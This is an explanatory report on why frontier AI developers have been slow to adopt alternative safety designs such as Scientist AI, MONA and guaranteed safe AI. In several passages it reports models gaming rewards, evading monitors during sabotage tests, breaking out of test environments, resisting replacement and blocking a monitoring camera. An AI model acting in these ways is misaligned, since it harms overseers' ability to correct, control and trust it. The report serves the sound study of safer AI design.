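# Why AI developers have been slow to adopt alternative safety designs

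## The current way of building AI, the alternatives, and what slow adoption means

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They all build their models in much the same way, which this report calls the conventional method. A neural network first learns to imitate an enormous body of human writing, then improves by trial and error on tasks that the developer scores, and finally goes into products with filters and monitors around it. Other researchers have proposed designs that they expect to be safer from the start, but no frontier developer is publicly known to have rebuilt its main product around one. The public record is incomplete, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that outsiders know little about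 how companies develop their most advanced models, especially those kept inside the company.

### How developers build a model

Training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers text, images and other material from across the internet, filters it, and has the network predict what comes next in billions or trillions of examples. After each error, the training process slightly adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI's summary of training content under the EU AI Act puts the text used to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, in the form's highest band, more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same band. Pretraining produces a base model, which contains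 a great deal of knowledge but often behaves erratically and follows instructions badly.

Reinforcement learning comes next, usually alongside some further training on chosen examples. The model attempts something, the developer's system scores the attempt, and the weights shift so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Yoshua Bengio is a Turing Award winner and the scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing an alternative design. Bengio (2026), in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, sorts this stage into three kinds of training:

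- Reasoning training uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The model learns to write out a "chain of thought" before it answers.
- Agentic training rewards the model for completing tasks in the outside world with software tools.
- Alignment training rewards behaviour that human raters approve of. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on human judgments, does most of the scoring.

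The developer then builds the model into a product, increasingly an agent, which is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. The developer gives the model memory, a web browser and access to a computer, and connects them with software known as scaffolding. It also adds safeguards at this stage: filters that block harmful requests or answers, and monitors that watch what the agent does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the model answers difficult prompts with the outer safeguards switched off, and separately describes the classifiers used with it in deployment. OpenAI also runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour on all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says requires significant compute.

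### The risks that critics trace to each stage

Misalignment is AI behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. Critics of the conventional method argue that its training stages produce misalignment and that the safeguards then have to contain it.

People wrote the text used in pretraining in pursuit of their own goals, and some of it records lying, flattery and the struggle to survive. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a system trained to imitate such text can reproduce these tendencies along with the knowledge. LawZero has an interest in this diagnosis because its proposal depends on it, but the survey *AI Deception* (2025) also lists data imitation among the sources of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, alongside two faults of reward-based training.

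One of those faults is a reward that fails to express what the developer wants. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training without doing what the developer intended. For example, a coding model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests can write a program that recognises the tests and does nothing else. Alignment training has a version of the same problem, because raters often prefer a flattering answer to a true one. The other fault is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model behaves as intended throughout training and testing but has learned a slightly different goal, and the difference appears only in new conditions. Bengio and colleagues add reward tampering, in which a system gains control of the scoring mechanism itself. They also point out that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so a capable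 goal-seeking system could come to do both without being rewarded for either.

Deploying AI as agents makes these problems more serious. A chatbot with a distorted goal produces a bad answer, but an agent can act on that goal before a person steps in. Agents at several companies did so in 2026, when they broke out of test environments.

Models may also find ways around the safeguards. In a CBS News interview published as *We're racing towards huge dangers*, Bengio compared current training to rewarding drivers for arriving early while placing speed detectors along the highway. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. The parallel in AI is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. OpenAI's findings give the comparison some support. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes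 carry out sabotage tasks without the company's internal monitors noticing.

Adding more safeguards helps only if they fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, but if they always fail together, the probability stays at one in ten and nine of the safeguards add nothing. Even someone who thinks the present design is fairly safe therefore has a reason to want a different one, since a system built on other principles might fail on different occasions.

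The misbehaviour is well documented, but its causes are less certain, and Bengio presents his account of them as hypotheses. A model that resists replacement in a test may be imitating stories about machines that resist replacement, or it may have learned through reinforcement that staying in operation leads to reward. The distinction matters because better pretraining data might fix the first problem but probably not the second.

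### Design, safeguard or procedure

An alternative safety design is a different training objective, architecture or form of system, chosen so that a class of dangerous behaviour is unlikely to arise. One example is a non-agentic system, which predicts or explains without pursuing a goal through its outputs. LawZero's proposal, Scientist AI, starts from a predictor of this kind. An add-on safeguard is a filter, monitor or access rule placed around a model without changing the model's design. Procedural steps, such as testing before release, a staged launch or a delay, change when a model becomes available and who can use it.

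A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine removing each measure. Removing the filter would leave the same weights but let the model answer more freely, and removing the delay would bring the same product out sooner. Only removing the design would result in a different model.

Dung and Mai make a similar distinction, separating methods that work through training and design from monitoring, adversarial testing and governance. Among the training and design methods, they reserve the term "safety by design" for those that aim at principled guarantees. Most of these depart from the standard recipe of pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and RLHF. Three cases do not fit this distinction neatly.

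Training on human ratings (RLHF) changes the weights, and its inventors had safety partly in mind. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) groups it with "other safe-by-design methods". On a literal reading of the definition above, RLHF was an alternative design when it was new. It no longer counts as one because it has become part of the baseline that alternatives are compared against. Dung and Mai describe it as a default ingredient that costs only a moderate amount, fits on top of other training and makes a base model more usable. Developers have therefore adopted a change in training that promised more safety, in a case where it also gave them a better product.

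A classifier that blocks dangerous answers is an add-on safeguard, however sophisticated it is. The way companies describe their work causes confusion about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' plans for managing severe risks, quotes the framework of xAI, the developer of Grok. The framework lists both training the model to decline harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs as safeguards that xAI designs "into our models". Of these, only the refusal training changes the model itself. If a developer used the classifier's verdicts as a reward during training, those verdicts would shape the model's weights, but the method would still be the conventional one.

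The hardest case is a non-agentic predictor that only checks an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose having the predictor estimate the probability that an action will cause harm, and allowing the action only if the estimate falls below a threshold. The predictor has a new design, but the agent that customers use is still built by the conventional method, so a company that installed the checker would adopt a new kind of safeguard without changing the design of its product. Bengio treats the checker as a first step. In April 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that it would reduce risk to some extent and allow time to develop a later version. In that version one network would both propose actions and judge them, which would be a change of design.

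Besides adding safeguards to finished models, developers build some safety measures into the training process. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes making a model better behaved by adding synthetic text to its pretraining data, without a new algorithm or architecture. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Both approaches improve the conventional method of building AI rather than replace it.

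### Slow compared with what

Whether adoption has been slow depends on the yardstick, and the proposals do badly by some and tolerably by others.

Bengio and colleagues set out the plan for Scientist AI in 2025. The formal argument for the safety of its predictor came only on 2 July 2026, with the paper announced in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Companies have had three months since then, which is a short time to rebuild a main product around a mathematical result. Other ideas for training safer systems date from 2018 or earlier, so developers have had much longer to adopt them.

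Readiness is a fairer standard, though it makes the critics' case harder to argue, because a company cannot be slow to adopt something that nobody has built. In April 2026 Bengio agreed with his interviewer that the next step was a "scrappy" first system, one that would probably not meet the conditions of his proofs. But readiness depends partly on the companies themselves. The guarantees apply only to a model trained from scratch, and Bengio expects that a full agentic version would need about as much computing power as a state-of-the-art model. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy by then, far less than that would cost. If the people who could pay for the decisive test wait for someone else to run it, the design can stay unready indefinitely. It therefore makes sense to ask both whether developers have changed their products and whether they have spent anything substantial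 on finding out if they should.

A third comparison is how quickly developers adopt other methods. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a product manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers. He said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These figures come from one vendor and cover only its own orders, so they are weak evidence about the whole industry. They suggest, though, that developers can shift a great deal of effort within half a year when a method yields more capable products.

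Reinforcement learning extended the method developers already used, though, and designs that would replace that method have trouble gaining adoption even when they promise more capability. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) reports that several prominent researchers who doubt that larger language models will reach human-level intelligence have left frontier companies to build alternatives, which have little to do with safety. Some of the slowness to adopt safety designs therefore looks like ordinary reluctance to abandon a method that keeps working, rather than indifference to risk.

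### The argument and its rivals

The usual explanation of slow adoption is economic. As a series of premises, it runs as follows:

1. A workable safer design exists, or would exist after a reasonable investment.
2. It costs more than the conventional method, either through an alignment tax (the capability, compute, money or time that a developer gives up by choosing the safer of two ways to build a system) or through the one-off cost of switching.
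3. A developer that pays this cost loses ground to competitors that do not.
4. Investors and other funders penalise the loss.
5. The developer cannot show the safety benefit in time for customers, funders or governments to reward it.

If all five premises are true, a developer can sincerely believe that everyone would be better off if the whole industry changed, and still stay with the conventional method. Bengio gave 80,000 Hours a version of this explanation when he called the companies' risk-taking "locally rational". The premises also depend on one another. A design that cost nothing extra would not make a developer fall behind its competitors, and a benefit that buyers could see might bring in enough revenue to cover the extra cost.

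Two other explanations can account for the same facts. One is that the designs do not work yet, in which case the first premise is false and the other four have nothing to explain. Bengio concedes much of this. He said in the same interview that companies do not know how to stay competitive while strongly guaranteeing safety, and that most would use a technique that did both if they had one. Wiblin, the interviewer, argued that companies should be investing heavily in Scientist AI if it might be more capable as well as more honest, as Bengio believes. Bengio replied that they did not yet understand the proposal, whose mathematics he had not yet published, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small changes to the current method.

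The remaining explanation is that developers think their own approach is safer, or at least more promising. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls alignment of the model "the primary lever" against misbehaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer. It reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A company that sees such gains may well prefer to improve a method it knows.

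These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations. If the main obstacle is that the alternatives aren't ready, developers should adopt one fairly soon after it is convincingly demonstrated at scale. If the main obstacle is cost and competition, even a proven design would go unused until it became cheap or a rule bound every developer at once. If developers trust their own method, they would keep it even if an alternative cost the same, and their safety researchers would defend the choice on technical grounds. Company statements alone will rarely show which explanation is right, because a developer that could not afford to change would also have a strong reason to describe its present approach as the safer one.

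## The main alternative designs and the evidence for each

Scientist AI is the most ambitious of the alternative designs, but LawZero has not yet published results from a trained version. The other proposals range from narrow tools that scientists already use to a mathematical framework that nobody has applied to a general-purpose model. Unreadiness therefore explains much of the slow adoption of some designs but very little of it for others.

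### How Scientist AI would work

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. It would combine a world model, which generates theories to account for data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They made their case without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplied the mathematics for the core component, the Predictor. This neural network receives a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

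The design is meant to prevent "implicit agency", meaning goal-seeking that the developer never specified and may not be able to detect in the system's answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces much of the problem to training models as assistants that aim to please. The Predictor is not trained as an assistant. It should be able to forecast what a manipulative person or machine will do, but its training does not reward it for manipulating anyone.

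The first step in building Scientist AI would be to label its training data, a process Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualisation. A conventional model learns to continue text, so a false claim that many people repeat is a likely continuation. Scientist AI's training data would mark every record as either a factual observation, such as a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement, or a communication act, which reports that a particular source said something at a particular time. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society page which claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The record would state only that the society made this claim in 2025. The Predictor would treat the claim itself as a hypothesis and give it a very low probability, because it conflicts with most of the other data. This labelling should let the system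 use human writing about lies and self-preservation as evidence about people, without copying the behaviour.

From this dataset the Predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities an ideal reasoner would hold after weighing all the evidence. For any theory about the world, Bayes' rule gives:

P(theory | data) = P(data | theory) × P(theory) / P(data)

P(theory) is the prior, the theory's probability before any evidence. The design gives higher priors to theories with shorter descriptions. P(data | theory) measures how well the theory predicts what people observed. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for statements about the whole world, so the network approximates it. Its training objective must fall to zero only when every answer matches the posterior.

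In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that such a system should become safer with more computing power, because extra computation brings it closer to the one correct solution. They cited experiments suggesting that conventional models instead become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. OpenAI reported fewer flags for serious misbehaviour for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, which suggests that this trend is not inevitable.

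A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that might account for an observation. If a source claims that a compound has some property, the Explainer's candidates must include that the compound does have it, and may also include a commercial motive for the claim. The Predictor then assigns each candidate a probability, so it must estimate what is true even in subjects where the data contain few verified facts.

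The Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over the Explainer's candidates, and the two answers should agree. The probability that a road is wet, for example, should satisfy:

P(wet) = P(rain) × P(wet | rain) + P(no rain) × P(wet | no rain)

The training objective penalises a Predictor that breaks this rule. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether frontier models, which receive no such training, already follow the rule when they must infer the hidden fact from evidence. It cites earlier work in which language models broke simpler rules, including the rule that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone. Such errors indicate how much the new training would have to change a model, but not whether it would succeed.

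### Training without rewards for consequences

The central safety feature, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, restricts how developers train the Predictor. They may correct it for giving the wrong probability, but they may never reward it, or choose between versions of it, because of what happened after it gave an answer. This rules out reinforcement learning on the effects of its outputs, and also subtler practices, such as keeping whichever version made the fewest errors after release. Developers can record later events only as ordinary data for a new training run.

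Formally, a consequence-invariant Predictor must give the same answers when we swap the labels of future outcomes that the prior treats as equally likely, such as heads and tails for a coin tossed after training. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast influences the direction. An invariant Predictor cannot steer the number towards +5 from every starting point, because any pull towards +5 on one side of zero comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It could still hold the number at zero, which the swap leaves unchanged. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world contains, which Bengio and colleagues leave open.

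They do not require the Predictor to satisfy this condition throughout training, because an unfinished network will make lopsided errors. They require only that the training process treat symmetrical Predictors alike. They acknowledge that outsiders would find even this requirement hard to check from a system's behaviour.

Separate software, which people can inspect, controls how the Predictor's answers are used. Before it releases an answer or allows an action, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm with and without that step. It blocks the step if taking it would raise the log-odds of the harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a set amount or more. Going from a 1% to a 2% chance of harm adds about 0.7, and so does going from 0.1% to 0.2%, so the threshold responds to relative increases in risk. The rule assumes that withholding is safe, which is reasonable for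 most chatbot answers but not for something like a medical alarm, where silence can also do harm.

### The safety bound

Even with an honest objective, training passes through many imperfect Predictors, and one of them might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its guarded answers, over a whole deployment, would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. The exact posterior serves as the judge of how much they raise it. The theorem states that at every step of training:

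probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into bands by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within any band. If R were one in a billion and C were at most a thousand, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

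The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. The hard part is showing that C and R are small. If training could multiply the dangerous share by a billion in the example above, the bound would equal one and give no reassurance.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many errors in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to wrongly approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users, or 10,000 messages in total, before severe harm resulted. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

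The errors would probably not be independent, though. Neural networks generalise, so a Predictor that underestimates psychological harm in one conversation is likely to do so in similar ones, and a single blind spot could account for most of the 10,000 errors. The mathematical appendix allows for this. The estimate weakens if the network can vary in ways that produce harmful errors without much effect on its training score.

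C should be small because nothing in the training favours dangerous Predictors. They could become more common only by accident, if some property that training does favour happened to accompany danger. This argument is plausible, but nobody can calculate C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Sampling is also difficult because a randomly initialised network almost never scores as well as a fully trained one. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics for sampling rare states might help.

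### What the bound assumes and leaves out

The safety argument also requires the prior and the data to be neutral, meaning that nobody has chosen them to make an honest answer lead to harm. The training must include enough questions about harm. Finally, the exact posterior must be safe behind the guardrail over a full deployment. The guardrail's rule does not guarantee this, because many answers that each add an acceptable amount of risk could together add too much.

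Contextualisation is the largest engineering gap. Bengio and colleagues provide only a set of requirements for it, not a completed algorithm. To match today's models, a working version would probably have to process trillions of words and identify who is claiming what in each passage. The Predictor treats its records as true, so if a false claim were filed as a measurement, it would be used as evidence. The proposed precaution is to classify most sources as communication acts by default and to make the system more uncertain where the data are doubtful.

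Bengio and colleagues also list what the safety argument does not cover:

- Honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power.
- People who deliberately use an honest Predictor to cause harm.
- Hazards that the posterior itself fails to recognise because the data say too little about them.
- Hostile inputs written to manipulate the system.
- Agents built around the Predictor, and groups of Predictors that interact.

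The case for accuracy is less complete than the case for safety, because it holds only as data and computation grow without limit and relies on informal assumptions about how the network interprets language. The theorem does not establish LawZero's claim, made when it announced the paper, that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". A useless Predictor that gave the same answer to every question would also satisfy the symmetry condition.

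The design would also prevent developers from using reinforcement learning, which they now rely on, to improve the Predictor according to the results of its answers. Averaging over explanations takes extra computation for each question, and the guardrail will sometimes withhold an answer that a customer wants. However, Bengio and colleagues argue, though they have not tested it, that a Predictor could in principle predict text as well as a language model with the same architecture, data and compute, because relabelling the data loses no information.

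### Objections to Scientist AI

One worry is that a system trained to predict accurately would learn to make the world more predictable, or to make its own forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues reply that training never rewards this, because the data are fixed and later outcomes don't affect the current run. Self-fulfilling forecasts remain a practical problem even for a system without goals. A published price forecast can move the market, so several different forecasts might each come true if published. The design leaves the choice among them to the outer software, which must follow explicit rules that people have audited.

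Another objection is that a model's answers may not reflect its internal knowledge, which researchers call the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Scientist AI would have to state its reasoning in ordinary language and give each statement a probability. An explanation that sounded good but did not support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, and training would penalise it. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, since a network could contain knowledge that does not appear in its statements.

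Critics outside LawZero doubt that the design would stay safe in use. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a successful system would have the same alignment failures as agents, and that the method falls short in both theory and practice. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, which discusses Bengio's earlier work, makes the narrower point that the argument that the system has no goals covers only a predictor on its own. Anyone can turn the predictor into an agent by adding software around it, and the design cannot prevent this, so keeping it non-agentic is a matter of governance.

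The 2026 paper largely accepts the second criticism. It places any agency in the outer software and leaves the safety of such agents to future work. In his April interview with Wiblin, Bengio described how an agentic version might work. The software would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. He believes similar mathematics can provide guarantees for this version. Until he publishes that work, the criticism still applies to agents, the kind of product companies most want to sell.

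Wiblin also reported a concern that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because frontier models advance so quickly and are so expensive to match. Bengio answered that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies trying several approaches at once. That is a good argument for funding the research, but a company deciding what to build next year would need to know whether the system works.

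### LawZero's turn to nearer goals

Bengio told CBS News that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and then the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had led him to expect serious trouble sooner. He said LawZero had therefore shifted towards shorter-term goals, in particular showing that a different way of training need not lead almost systematically to reward hacking. This aim is more modest than building a system with mathematical guarantees and should be easier to test. If two models of similar ability learned the same tasks and only the conventional one cheated, other developers could try to reproduce the result.

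No such result has appeared yet. LawZero's *Research* page presents three works, and only one reports experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of existing language models, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, while the models read a particular sentence. When asked which sentence had been disturbed, the models often answered with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances was dropout, which developers use in training, so a model may be able to tell when it is being trained. This adds to the case against the conventional method, but the experiment did not test any version of Scientist AI.

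LawZero's first product will probably be a guardrail that attaches to existing models. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that this was the immediate goal of the organisation, which had about 40 staff. Its vice-president of operations, Catherine Saine, hoped to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian developer, but LawZero had not decided what it would eventually sell. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an article favourable to the project, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

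Even a guardrail may need to be very large. When Bengio launched LawZero in 2025, he said that it must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). Otherwise the agent could cause harm in ways the guardrail would not foresee. A small demonstration could therefore show that the training method works but still be too weak to supervise a frontier model. Bengio says he plans to use the demonstration to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for the large version.

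Frontier developers could test this design at modest scale before building the large version, because they already have suitable models. Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning an existing language model with the new objective could provide evidence about the resulting Predictor's safety and accuracy, although the guarantees do not cover a Predictor that starts from such a model. They also propose checks that need fewer resources, such as whether the system gives the same probability to a claim and its translation, and whether it distinguishes "someone said x" from "x is true".

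### Guaranteed safe AI

Unlike Scientist AI, guaranteed safe AI relies on proof rather than honest training. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, set out the framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Other people can check this certificate, which may be a complete proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

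The approach could protect people from a system that nobody understands internally, because the certificate concerns what the system does. But the system may do only what the verifier can check, which makes it less general. Researchers have proved properties of small networks, including aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each (Katz et al., 2017). Frontier models are vastly larger, and nobody has written a mathematical specification for most of what people ask of them.

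The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the idea with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. Its original plan was to have a "gatekeeper" check an AI system's proposals in particular areas, such as managing an electricity grid. A grid is a more realistic target than a general assistant because engineers already have good models of it.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a mathematical model and that no model of the physical world is complete enough to guarantee safety. Supporters of the framework accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model, but reply that a cautious model can include its own uncertainty and that a limit on risk is still better than the informal testing developers do now. That reply is stronger for well-understood engineering systems than for a general agent that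 deals with people.

### Models built to be interpretable

OpenAI has tried an alternative architecture, described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025). In an ordinary language model, each unit connects to thousands of others, which makes the model's reasoning very hard to trace. The researchers forced nearly all of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each unit kept only a few connections. They then removed everything a particular task did not need. For a task such as closing a quotation with the same type of mark that opened it, the remaining part was small enough for a person to follow.

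Interpretability could let a developer find deception that a model's answers conceal, though it doesn't make the model well behaved. Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models, which are designed to be interpretable, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas frontier models have many billions.

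The researchers suggested that small sparse models could help explain ordinary ones, and reported early results from linking the two. They did not propose using the design for commercial models, where the obvious objection is that nobody would accept such a penalty. OpenAI has funded research on a different design, but it intends to use the results to understand the models it already builds.

### Rewarding approved steps

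MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", is a reinforcement learning method that Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in January 2025. Conventional training can reward an early action because it led to a high score several steps later, so a model can learn a multi-step way to cheat. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of whether it is sensible. The overseer may think ahead, but later success never adds to the reward for earlier steps.

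In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write easy tests that its later code could pass. Under MONA, the test-writing step earned no reward when the code later passed, so the model had no incentive to make the tests easy. MONA showed similar benefits in a loan-decision task and in a simple simulated world where an agent could block a camera that was monitoring it.

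MONA doesn't stop a model from cheating within a single step. It also gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise, possibly including the discoveries that make reinforcement learning attractive. Farquhar and colleagues reply that developers can give the overseer better information and help from other AI systems, and that losing some performance may be worthwhile where people could not detect a scheme spread over many steps. The experiments were small compared with frontier training. Google DeepMind has not announced that it trains its Gemini models this way, although it could be doing so privately.

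### Narrow and tool AI

A simpler way to reduce risk is to build systems that can do less. Bengio and colleagues write that a developer can restrict a system's knowledge to one field, limit the actions it can take, or limit how far ahead it can plan. A tool AI goes further and acts only when a person uses it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a successful example. It is not expected to resist being switched off, and it has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins.

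These limits remove the combination of broad ability and independent action that makes loss of control possible, but they also rule out the general-purpose worker that AI companies hope to sell. Bengio told TIME, in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, that society does not need agents to gain the benefits of AI. Part of the reason, according to the 2025 proposal, is that a system that predicts the results of experiments can help choose which ones to run. The main counterargument is that users gain so much from automation that tools tend to become agents. Bengio's argument is convincing for scientific research but less so for office work, where much of what a customer pays for is having the task done.

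### How ready the designs are

| Design | Main risk it addresses | Main sacrifice | Largest known trial | Known use by frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Hidden goals and deception | Reinforcement learning on the effects of answers | No published trial of a trained version | None |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Any harm covered by the specification | Generality | Proofs about small networks in narrow uses | None for a general model |
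| Weight-sparse models | Deception that people cannot see | 100 to 1,000 times more compute | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | Research at OpenAI |
| MONA | Reward hacking over several steps | Good plans the overseer does not recognise | Small experiments with language models | Research at Google DeepMind |
| Narrow and tool AI | Loss of control over general agents | General-purpose automation | Widely used products such as AlphaFold | Yes, alongside general agents |

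Scientist AI, guaranteed safe AI and weight-sparse models are not ready for use in a general assistant, which is enough to explain why no company sells one based on them. Scientist AI has no trained version, guaranteed safe AI lacks specifications for general tasks, and weight-sparse models cost far too much to run. Even a developer that cared only about safety could not switch its main product to any of them today.

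Unreadiness is a weaker explanation for the slow adoption of MONA, which fits into the reinforcement learning that developers already do. Google DeepMind, which developed MONA, has the staff and models to test it at scale. If the company isn't using it, the more likely reason is that MONA would reduce performance. Unreadiness doesn't explain why developers have chosen general agents over narrow AI as their main products, since they already build narrow systems.

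Unreadiness also doesn't explain why developers have done so little testing. No frontier developer is known to have tried the Scientist AI objective on one of its own models, even though that would need neither a frontier-scale run nor a finished proof. The mathematics became public only in July 2026, so the lack of testing is weak evidence of reluctance for now. The evidence would become much stronger if LawZero showed a clear reduction in reward hacking in 2027 and the large companies still did not try to reproduce the result.

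## The developers' reasons for improving the current method

Frontier developers argue that they will make AI safe sooner by working on the systems they have than by starting again with a different design. They do not claim that the conventional method already produces safe systems. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The developers give several reasons for their approach, and a reader could accept some and reject others.

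### Learning from real systems

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that researchers need to learn by experiment because they cannot foresee every fault of an advanced system by reasoning about it, and because some of the most serious faults may appear only in models of nearly human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. Anthropic concluded that safety researchers need access to frontier models.

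That conclusion does not favour any particular design, because a large model built in a new way could also be a frontier model. It supports the current method only if that method will remain the main route to more capable AI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers explicitly assume that it will for the foreseeable future, and they look for safety measures that a developer could put in place at any point. If they are right, research on another design may never affect the systems that matter most. But Google DeepMind is one of the few companies that will decide whether the current method continues, so its prediction partly describes its own plans.

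OpenAI extends the argument from studying models to releasing them. It used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated early systems with unusual caution and at first withheld its GPT-2 model. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company instead describes AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argues that releasing each system helps developers learn how to make the next one safe.

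A case from July 2026 supports part of this. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. Theory could have predicted that a persistent model would cause trouble, but it could hardly have predicted which problems the tests would miss. Because OpenAI learned this from internal use, the case is better evidence for experimenting with real systems than for selling them.

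Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history in its account of iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) reported his concern that the account biases OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, written by a contributor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and published by MIRI, makes a broader objection. It argues that continuous progress can still be fast, and OpenAI itself expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years. It also argues that people can learn from mistakes only if they survive them. In 2023, OpenAI had acknowledged that its alignment techniques rely on human supervision and would not work on systems much smarter than people. The objection is strong for failures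 too large to reverse, but much weaker for problems like reward hacking in coding tasks, where developers can observe a fault, correct the training and test again.

### Staying at the frontier

Another argument concerns what happens if a cautious company falls behind. It has four premises:

1. Other companies will build advanced AI whether or not the cautious one takes part.
2. Useful safety research requires models near the frontier.
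3. A company at the frontier can put its findings into widely used products.
4. Its participation does not speed up its competitors enough to cancel these benefits.

If all four claims are true, a change of design that caused a careful company to lose its position could make the world less safe, even if the new design were better.

Anthropic admits that the last premise is uncertain, because research motivated by safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and then began releasing models to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The delay is some evidence that the company was once willing to put research ahead of sales.

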